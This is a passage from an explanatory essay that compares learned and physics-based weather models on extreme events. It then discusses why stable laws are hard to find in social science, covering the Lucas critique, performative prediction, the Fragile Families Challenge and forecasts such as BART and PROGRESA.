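A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box changes, a few minutes at a time. Approximate formulas represent processes smaller than a box, such as single thunderclouds. A learned model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, usually six or more, from its current state, then uses that prediction as its next input. Researchers don't write the equations of motion into it. They usually fit it to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

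Learned weather models now have better average scores than physics-based ones. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. But extreme weather hardly affects a score averaged over every place and day.

### Taking the strong storms out

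Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, from scratch on different versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. One was complete. Another left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data and nearly all the tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. A third left out as much data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5.

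One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained with strong storms took Lee's pressure below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained without them first forecast that Lee would weaken, then kept its pressure above 980 for the whole five days. The results for all 20 storms were similar. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the networks trained without strong storms weakened it towards strengths found in that data. Yet they were as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

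The networks' training data did include such low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. But those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while a tropical cyclone draws its energy from water vapour condensing over a warm sea and has its strongest winds near the centre. Low pressure and strong wind go together much more closely in the tropics than elsewhere. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were more useful training examples. Networks whose training data left out strong tropical cyclones from just the western Pacific, or just the North Atlantic, did much better on that ocean's Category 5 storms than networks trained without any strong tropical cyclones. They forecast pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of those storms, although they were usually less accurate than networks trained on all the data.

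The researchers also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a law that holds approximately in tropical cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g × dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed, g the strength of gravity, and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 20 degrees latitude, if the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, the surface of equal pressure must slope down towards the centre by about 5 metres per kilometre. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this law, but the forecast cyclones did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the networks were trained on all the data. The networks could therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without reproducing the law, but only if their training data contained similar storms.

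Sun and colleagues tested one kind of extreme and one early model, which they chose partly because it took little compute to train. Their comparison is still unusually well controlled because only the training data differed.

### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested newer models on a much larger set of events. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

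They compared HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, with GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi. Over all days, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (the time between making a forecast and the weather it describes), with the widest gap in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and generally underestimated how extreme the actual ones were. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

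Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models interpolate between past weather patterns and behave as if they had "an implicit cap" near the most extreme value in their training data, a limit the equations don't have. The researchers expected learned models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble, because those models train on the same data.

### Why an average must undershoot

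Two replies appeared in October 2026: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). Both point out that the learned models in Zhang's study give a single forecast and are trained to minimize average error, usually squared error. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, so it will be too low on days selected because they turned out very hot.

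Suppose that on certain summer days, the best available information implies that the temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The old record is 40 °C. The ideal single forecast is 38 °C on each of those days.

| Days included in the test | Share of days | Average temperature | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
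| Above 41 °C | 7% | 41.9 °C | 3.9 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |

The forecast has no upper limit, and no other single number would do better over all the days. Yet its error on the selected days grows almost linearly with the margin by which they break the record, as in Zhang's results. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this happens in general, because the forecast averages over high and low outcomes while the test keeps only the high ones.

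This means that growing errors are not evidence of a cap, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation of the weather, so it can reach extreme values that an average smooths away. But if it differed from the real weather only by chance, it would reach those values on the wrong days as often as the right ones. On record days it would then be too low by as much, on average, as the averaged forecast, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

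For temperature, part of that advantage came from the data used to score the forecasts. By custom, researchers score learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Zhang and colleagues also scored HRES and versions of two learned models against the operational analysis alone, and HRES still won. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 with both references. For heat records in ERA5, forecast two days ahead, the typical errors (root mean square) were:

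| Scored against | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C |
| Operational analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C |

Both rows use the same forecasts and events, but the winner changes. It also changed when the comparison was limited to cases in which both models had forecast a heat record, which avoids selecting days by their outcome. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records whichever reference was used, so its advantage there is better established.

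### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Because the atmosphere is chaotic, forecasters also run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 15 of 50 members exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a new one is 30%. Learned ensembles produce different members by adding random noise inside the network. Researchers can then score the probabilities on all days, so predicting records that don't happen also worsens a model's score. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if not), and lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not.

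Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which adjusts the ensemble's average and spread at each place using a simple formula fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

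| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. In the 38 °C example, the temperature would exceed all 50 members on one day in 51, and nearly all of those days would be record days. Since records fall on 16% of days, about 12% of record days would be hotter than every member. The learned ensembles were close to that figure, though the real days were not all like the example. The correction, which contains no physics, removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses, so many of those misses came from a regular error in surface temperature and too narrow a spread. The learned ensembles still had better Brier scores than the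 corrected ensemble.

These results also depend on the reference data used to score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, on which developers had adjusted both learned ensembles. Against ERA5, the comparison on records was mixed. ERA5 has 622,799 record cases for 2022 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, the learned ensembles again did better than the physics-based ensemble. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than all the learned ensembles' members, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

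Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts from four learned ensembles up to ten days ahead on a coarser grid, mainly against ERA5. Their score measures how well an ensemble predicts both the chance that a record will be broken and by how much. For heat, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at two days and 2–10% better at ten days. For cold, their advantage shrank from 34–41% to 9–17% over the same lead times.

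They also raised the threshold beyond the old record, in units of how much a month's hottest temperature usually varies from year to year. At two units above the record, the learned ensembles' advantage in forecasting heat two days ahead was 55–62%. But temperatures passed that threshold in only 28 cases, and most of the advantage of all four learned ensembles came from days when they did not. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often, perhaps partly because its temperatures differ systematically from ERA5's. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

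Wind was harder than heat for the learned ensembles. In two-day forecasts of winds at the record, three of them were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, and the fourth, a reduced version of the model behind WeatherGen, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and one other learned ensemble were about 5% worse than the physics-based one. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to fail on records too, which looks wrong for heat, at least in 2022, and partly right for strong winds.

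Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 journal articles, found a similar weakness in cyclone forecasts. Learned models predict the path of a tropical cyclone well but tend to underestimate its strength. The review concludes that physics-based models are still better at predicting record-breaking events, but its formal search left out preprints such as the October replies. Averaging does more harm at longer range. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) found that several learned models matched or beat physics-based forecasts of ordinary temperatures 10 to 15 days ahead, partly because they blurred their forecasts, but caught less of the extreme heat.

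The argument about selection doesn't weaken the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues also chose storms for being extreme, but they tested every network on the same storms, and only the networks trained without strong storms failed so badly.

### How new is a record?

The heat and cyclone results are easier to reconcile if we consider what was new to the network. In July 2022, the temperature in Britain passed 40 °C for the first time, far outside the British record. But southern Spain often has such heat, and the training data cover the whole world. Among the four ways of being outside the data, a local record is a value beyond the observed range for one place, but for the whole atmosphere it may be closer to a new mix of familiar cases. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.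 A Category 5 cyclone was new in a stronger sense to a network whose training data had no cyclone above Category 2 in any ocean. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any local record.

Learned forecasts also depend on the equations. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations, so the model filled the gaps where there were no instruments. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) that learned models also generally start from an estimate of current weather made in the same way, and that researchers test them against such estimates.

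Google's newest system, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), reduces this dependence by using satellite images directly and learning from weather stations. But a forecast made at 14:00 still begins with a physics-based forecast for 08:00, calculated from the analysis for 06:00, and adds the satellite images taken since. The success of these systems shows that a forecasting model need not contain the equations, but not that anyone could have trained one as good without them.

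### A warmer world

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, started three learned models from simulated weather for 2049, in a world 2.9 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The models' ten-day forecasts were about as accurate as those for 2023. But Pangu-Weather's global temperature drifted down by 0.07 °C a day, and that of ECMWF's own learned model by 0.04 °C a day, towards the cooler climate of their training data. GraphCast's global average stayed correct only because land that was too cold offset tropical seas that were too warm. A drift of half a degree matters little in a ten-day forecast, but drift would matter more in a climate projection, which has to run for decades.

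A projection must also predict the effects of interventions, such as adding carbon dioxide to the air. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, studied learned models that imitate a physics-based climate model and run about a hundred times faster. They had trained an earlier version on simulations of 1940 to 2020, in which the sea warmed while carbon dioxide rose. When researchers made the sea 4 °C warmer but left carbon dioxide unchanged, the land warmed in the physics-based model but cooled in the learned one. The learned model had given carbon dioxide too much weight and sea temperature too little. Its training data could not correct this, because the two had always risen together.

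Clark and colleagues separated the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide with an experiment inside the physics-based model. They ran nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 °C a year while carbon dioxide changed every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of a central value and four times it. Like random assignment in a drug trial, this removed the correlation between the two variables. A new learned model, trained on a mixture that included these runs, reproduced the physics-based model's response to a 4 °C warmer sea with a typical error of 0.22 °C. The same model trained without the random runs did worse. Nobody can vary the Earth's carbon dioxide at random, so the data had to come from the equations, and the learned model inherits the physics-based model's errors about the real climate.

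## Why are stable principles hard to find in social science?

Climate modellers can place some trust in a simulation with more carbon dioxide because the same equations govern air whatever people do. Economists have a harder task when they simulate a new policy, because people change their behaviour when they find out about it, and the records describe how they behaved before.

### A trade-off that disappears

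In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. By the 1960s, many economists thought a government could have permanently higher output if it accepted more inflation. In 1976, Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* used a simple model to explain why this relation would break down if a government tried to exploit it.

In the model, suppliers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises more than they expected, they partly mistake the rise for stronger demand for their product, and they produce more. If everyone expected the rise, nobody makes this mistake. Output therefore responds only to surprise inflation:

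y = α(π − πᵉ)

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 0.5 and all the data come from years in which people expected 2% inflation. Output was 0.5% below normal in years with 1% inflation and 1% above normal in years with 4%. An economist who fits a line to these data gets y = 0.5π − 1, which matches every year exactly.

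According to this line, inflation of 5% will keep output 1.5% above normal, a gain of 3α. It does in the first year, but once people expect 5%, the gain is zero. To keep output 1.5% above normal, the government would need 8% inflation next, and then 11%. If it returned to 2% while people still expected 5%, output would fall 1.5% below normal.

Even α, the response of output to a surprise rise in the general price level, can change with policy. Suppliers judge from experience how much of a price rise is probably general. In Lucas's model, α is proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general level. If the two variances start out equal and erratic policy makes σ² nine times as large, the fraction falls from one half to one tenth, and the same surprise raises output by only a fifth as much.

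Lucas also considered a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the interest rate is 14%. Using the machine for a year then costs 100 × 1.14 − 85 = 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of a new machine to 90 this year and next, so the used machine is worth 76.5 next year and the year's use costs 90 × 1.14 − 76.5 = 26.1. If the credit ends after one year, the firm pays 90 now but the used machine is worth 85 next year, so the year's use costs 90 × 1.14 − 85 = 17.6. The temporary credit lowers the cost by 11.4 and the permanent one by 2.9. Economists had been estimating the effect of such credits as if firms expected them to be permanent. Lucas calculated that the true effect on the capital firms want could be 4.5 to 7 times as large if the credit came and went, though he expected delays in investment to reduce the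 difference.

Lucas granted that the economic models of the time forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters continually adjusted their equations to correct for recent errors, and he argued that the resulting success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. He wrote that the Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the period's inflation but not its later worsening. In the United States, inflation rose from about 5.5% in 1969 to 9% in 1975, while unemployment rose from 3.5% to 8.5%. A sharp increase in oil prices explains part of this, so the episode is not a clean test of his model.

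### Do preferences stay the same?

Lucas's remedy was to model people's preferences, constraints and expectations, and calculate how they would act under a new policy. Economists call this a structural model. Someone who knows the equation above, and knows that people come to expect whatever inflation a government regularly produces, can predict that 5% inflation will bring no lasting gain, even if they have never observed inflation at that rate. Lucas thought this would work only for policies that people understand, such as announced rules. If a government makes a series of unannounced decisions, economists cannot know what people expect, and he doubted that any future model could forecast the response.

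The remedy also requires the parameters of the structural model, often called "deep", to be more autonomous than the old relations. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) tested this with a model of the kind central banks use, fitted to 184 quarters of American data. In the standard version, firms can reset their prices only at random times, with a fixed probability each quarter. If that probability is 25%, a firm keeps its price for a year on average. When the probability was allowed to drift, the estimates showed that firms kept their prices for less time when inflation was high and for longer when it was low. A central bank that used the low-inflation figure to predict the effects of higher inflation would repeat the mistake Lucas had described.

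Drift in an estimated parameter does not prove that people's preferences have changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez describe an economy where people are always equally patient. An economist who wrongly models the population as one household that lives forever will find that its patience appears to change with the birth rate. They suspect that the pricing parameters drift because the model is wrong about how firms decide when to change prices. Firms probably reset their prices when it is worth the trouble, which happens more often when inflation is high. Their evidence is limited by a short sample and by the model's assumption that the size of economic shocks never changed. They agree with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who argued in 1962 that whether a relation counts as structural depends on which changes one has in mind.

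Direct comparisons have not clearly favoured structural models. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, compared equations in which people look ahead with equations that use only past values. They looked for breaks in both at dates when American monetary policy changed, including 1979, when the central bank began to fight inflation much harder. Some of the forward-looking equations were less stable than the backward-looking ones and fitted the data far worse. By a rough measure, the backward-looking equations explained 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% in output relative to its potential, while the simplest forward-looking ones explained essentially none.

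Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offered an explanation for the stability of the backward-looking equations. He simulated an economy in which people form expectations as Lucas assumed, so that the critique was true by construction, and changed the central bank's behaviour by about as much as it had changed in the United States. He then fitted a backward-looking equation to the simulated data. Its coefficients shifted, but usually too little for standard tests to detect. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) reports a similar simulation in which the change in policy also altered the size of the equation's errors. Once the tests allowed for this, the critique did matter in practice.

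These studies suggest that an old relation may be good enough for predicting the effects of a modest policy change. They give little support for relying on it when the change is large because, as Estrella and Fuhrer point out, a relation that was stable under past changes may not be stable under untried ones. A structural model is the more reasonable choice for a large change, but only if its parameters do not depend on what is changing.

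### Laws that need a machine

In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright traces the problem to the way laws arise. She argues that regular behaviour generally comes from a "nomological machine", a stable arrangement of parts, shielded from interference, that behaves the same way each time it runs. Lima and Arun's pendulum, a lead cylinder on a thread, fits this description as long as the support is firm and the air is still. The solar system is a rare natural example, because hardly anything outside it disturbs the planets. Without shielding, the parts keep their capacities but the regularity disappears. Cartwright borrows an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who asked where a banknote will land if the wind sweeps it across a city square. The Earth attracts the note just as it attracts the lead cylinder, but no simple law gives its landing place.

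Physicists can build shielded arrangements in a laboratory, but such arrangements are rare in societies. The relation between inflation and output would hold steady only if banks, wage bargaining and people's expectations stayed the same, and nobody can shield a country from elections, wars and inventions. On this view, an economist who finds a regularity should expect it to last only as long as the arrangement that produced it.

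One reply is that the laws of physics apply to the banknote too, and physicists merely lack the measurements to calculate its path. Weather forecasting supports this reply, because forecasters use the equations of motion to predict the atmosphere several days ahead even though nothing shields it. But they know nearly all the forces that matter and can measure the starting state fairly well. Economists have no comparable list of the forces that shape a society, so the reply weakens Cartwright's claim about physics more than her claim about social science.

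Another reply is that people do build social machines. When the United States began auctioning radio licences in 1994, economists wrote detailed rules about who could bid, when, and with what information, and others tested auction designs in laboratories beforehand. The philosopher Francesco Guala has described this work as building an economic machine, and the auctions largely ran as planned. But results can depend heavily on the design. When European governments auctioned similar licences for mobile phone networks in 2000, Britain raised about 650 euros per resident and Switzerland about 20, partly because the Swiss design left as many bidders as licences. Confidence in the industry also fell during the year, which was outside the designers' control.

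Cartwright agrees that capacities can carry over from one arrangement to another. For example, people in most societies buy less of something when its price rises. This often lets us predict the direction of an effect, but its size depends on what else people can buy and how much they earn.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some predictions in social science change the outcome they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. If an economic forecast has enough authority, people act on it and change the outcome.

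Suppose a traffic service publishes an expected journey time for a road. If it publishes a short time, more drivers choose the road and the journey takes longer. Say that a published time of p minutes leads to an actual time of 60 − 0.5p minutes. A forecast of 30 minutes then leads to a journey of 45 minutes, a forecast of 50 leads to one of 35, and a forecast of 40 is correct.

In 1954, Herbert Simon, and independently Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecast will match the outcome it influences if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. When the forecast is at the lower limit, the outcome is at or above it. When the forecast is at the upper limit, the outcome is at or below it. Because the outcome doesn't jump as the forecast rises from one limit to the other, the two must be equal at some point.

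The service can find the answer without knowing the formula. It can publish 30, observe 45, publish 45, observe 37.5, and continue until it settles at 40. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for problems of this kind and proved a general version of this result. They showed that a model repeatedly refit to the latest data settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the actual time is 100 − 1.5p, the same procedure gives forecasts of 30, 55, 17.5 and 73.75, and the errors keep growing. Averaging each forecast with the latest observation solves the problem here, giving forecasts of 30, 42.5, 39.4 and 40.2. The service still has no theory of why drivers change roads, but it needs to observe the results of its own forecasts. Records from before it existed would not be enough, because putting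 a predictive model into use is itself an intervention, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, extends the result to outcomes that jump suddenly, if the forecaster may choose at random between slightly different forecasts. He also shows that a forecast can come true and still be useless. In a version of his example, depositors trust a famous forecaster, and a bank's probability of failure is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50% and one point below it for higher ones. If the forecaster always says about 50%, about half of such banks fail. The record gives no reason to change the forecast, but the forecast doesn't help tell which banks will fail. A forecast of 0% would be far more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.01 instead of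 0.25, because it would keep almost every bank safe. A forecast of 100% would be equally accurate because it would make almost every bank fail. When forecasts have this much influence, accuracy is not evidence that the forecaster understands banks.

### Friedman's defence of prediction

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of judging models by prediction alone in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". Critics had complained that economists assume firms maximise profits, although few managers do the calculations this would require. Friedman answered that a theory should not be judged by whether its assumptions are realistic. One can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he knows the equations of motion, even if he does not. One can also predict where leaves will be densest on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks the most sunlight and can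 move at will.

This defence works as long as whatever makes the "as if" model work continues. Leaves are dense on the sunny side because they grow better there. If a new building shades that side in July, Friedman's model implies that the leaves will move to another branch. In fact they will stay where they are, and only later growth will favour the light. Friedman accepted that a theory must specify the circumstances in which it works. But we can learn those circumstances from past predictions only if the circumstances have varied. In the inflation example, a model that is wrong about why output rises passes every test from the years of 2% expected inflation.

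In a lecture published in 1968, Friedman argued that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear once people came to expect the inflation. The data from previous years did not show this. He predicted it by considering how workers and employers would respond to rising prices, as Lucas later did more formally. The example is compatible with the claim that economists should judge theories by their predictions, because Friedman's prediction also tested his theory. But it does mean that a theory's success under one policy is weak evidence that it will succeed under another.

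### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists can also fail Friedman's test when the setting stays the same. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest based on a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and material hardship. They saw these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for others. The contest drew valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

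The organisers scored the predictions by R², the proportion by which they reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than with the average. A simple regression did almost as well as the best entries with four variables, which were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, so the choice of method made little difference.

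A prediction with a low score can still be useful, especially for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, compared with 21% whose main carer had been laid off, which makes the scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose a model identifies a tenth of families with a 24% risk of eviction, and the rest have a 4% risk. Its score is only about 0.06, but it has found a group six times as likely to be evicted as the rest. A charity could use that to decide where to direct its help, but it would not be enough for a court to determine what will happen to a particular family.

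Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the grades were so hard to predict. They divided the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is a child's grade average, X is everything recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part of the prediction error is the variation in grades among children with identical records, which no method can remove without new information. The second part is the error in estimating the average grade for such children. It can be large because the data had 12,942 variables and only 2,121 children with known grades for fitting a model. Even a linear model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions would have 500,500 coefficients.

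To find out what the records lacked, the researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, choosing many children whose grades were far from the best prediction. On a scale from 1 to 4, a boy they call Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had studied in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped this. Lola averaged 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04, and a neighbour had got her ready for school each morning. Hennessey averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. In the survey at age 9, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview, she described fights and being thrown out of the house.

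These stories are plausible, but it is easy to find a reason for a result that has already happened. Other children may have played games in the basement and kept their grades. The researchers reduced this risk by using interviewers who did not know the grades. They did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

### Three different limits

The Fragile Families result and the failure of the Phillips curve have different causes, though people sometimes cite them together as evidence that society has no stable laws. Even if researchers overcame both causes, chance would remain as a third limit.

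| Limit | Typical sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable mechanism | A model predicts well until conditions change | A more stable relation, or data from the new conditions |
| Missing measurement | Predictions are poor even when conditions stay the same | More or better measurements |
| Chance | Predictions are poor whatever anyone measures beforehand | A shorter forecast, or a forecast for a group |

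The Fragile Families Challenge could not have shown that mechanisms are unstable, because the teams trained and tested their models on families from the same study, at the same ages and in the same years. The models scored low because of missing measurements, chance, and too few cases to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues call all the variation among children with identical records "irreducible", but recording more about each child would remove part of it. A survey at age 9 could have recorded the help Lola was already getting from her neighbour, but not Charles's move to the basement, which came later.

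Nobody knows how much of the error is due to chance in this stricter sense. Better measurements can help in some cases. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used short essays by British children born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and later education, and did about as well as, or better than, expert assessments or genetic data. Those children grew up in a different country and period, and writing may reveal more about education than about evictions or layoffs.

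A missing measurement can also make a stable mechanism look unstable. In the inflation example, the relation y = α(π − πᵉ) held throughout, and the fitted line failed because it left out expected inflation. The omission did no harm while everyone expected 2%. If expectations had varied from year to year, the line would have fitted badly from the start, and the economist might have noticed the problem. Economists now survey households and professional forecasters about the inflation they expect, which makes this omission easier to avoid.

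Chance matters much less for averages than for individuals. Suppose a tutoring programme raises grades by 0.1 points on average, and grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.7. A randomised trial with 2,000 children in each group would measure that gain with a standard error of about 0.02, although nobody could predict a particular child's grade. A school board deciding whether to pay for the programme needs only the average gain, provided that it carries over to the board's own schools.

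## How well have the effects of untried policies been predicted?

A school board that adopts a tutoring programme because of another city's trial is predicting a result it has never observed. Some governments have even less evidence, because nobody has tried their policy anywhere. Forecasters can model how people make choices and calculate what they would choose under the new policy, apply the result of an experiment in one place to another, or look for regularities across many past cases. Researchers have checked all three approaches against real outcomes.

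### A new railway in San Francisco

Around 1970, planners usually forecast traffic with gravity models. These models divided a city into zones and assumed that travel between two zones rose with the number of people or jobs in each and fell with the travel time between them. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine (2002) that it was very hard to get a relevant answer from one about a new kind of transport.

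McFadden modelled the choices of individual travellers instead. In a simple version of his model, each option has a score that falls with every minute and every dollar it costs. The share of people who choose option j is

e^(score of j) ÷ Σ e^(score)

where Σ adds the terms for all the options. Suppose a minute lowers the score by 0.04 and a dollar lowers it by 0.4. A car trip of 30 minutes and $2 scores −2.0, and a bus trip of 60 minutes and $1 scores −2.8, so 69% of people drive and 31% take the bus. A researcher can estimate the two weights from choices like these before any train exists. A planned train that takes 50 minutes and costs $2 would also score −2.8. The formula then gives 53% of travellers to cars and 24% each to the bus and the train.

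The forecast assumes that people will mind a minute or a dollar spent on the train as much as one spent on a bus. McFadden tested this kind of model on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco Bay. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before the trains were in full service, and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Prediction minus actual |
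|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 points |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 points |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 points |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 points |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15%. McFadden's figure became one of the best-known successes of economic forecasting, but he was more cautious about it. He wrote in Access Magazine that his team had to some extent been "right for the wrong reasons." They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so underestimated how much it mattered to have a car or bus to get there. They had also overestimated bus use.

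The error for driving alone was 4.1 points, two-thirds of BART's share. Part of it may come from the formula, which makes a new option take the same proportion of travellers from every existing one. In the example, the ratio of drivers to bus passengers is 2.2 to 1 both before and after the train opens. A train resembles a bus more than a car, so it will probably take a larger proportion of the bus passengers. The formula would then predict too few car travellers and too many bus passengers, as the BART forecast did.

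The official forecast is also a weak benchmark. McFadden described it as a loose calculation from a gravity model with some boosterism added. Inflated forecasts remained common after his method was available. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* cites Don Pickrell's 1989 study of all ten federally funded American rail projects then in operation, which found that forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. Cities were competing for federal money, so these errors may reflect incentives more than methods.

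### Paying Mexican families to send children to school

In 1997, Mexico began paying poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The programme, PROGRESA, randomly assigned 320 villages to receive payments and 186 to a control group. The experiment measured the payments' effect, so economists could check a prediction made without using that measurement. Todd and Wolpin published such a check in 2006. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003), an earlier version, gives the details.

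Todd and Wolpin used data only from families that had not been paid to send a child to school, which meant the control group and the other villages before the programme began. Children could earn wages from about the age of 12, and a family that kept a child in school gave up those wages, which varied with the child's age and the distance to the nearest city. Todd and Wolpin used this variation to estimate a model in which a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will study, work or stay at home. They then added the payments to the family's budget and calculated what the family would choose.

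Among children aged 12 to 15 in the villages that received the payments, the predicted attendance rates were within one percentage point of the actual rates of about 75% for girls and 77% for boys. The model predicted that the payments would raise attendance among these girls by 10.1 points. The experiment showed a gain of 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the calculation.

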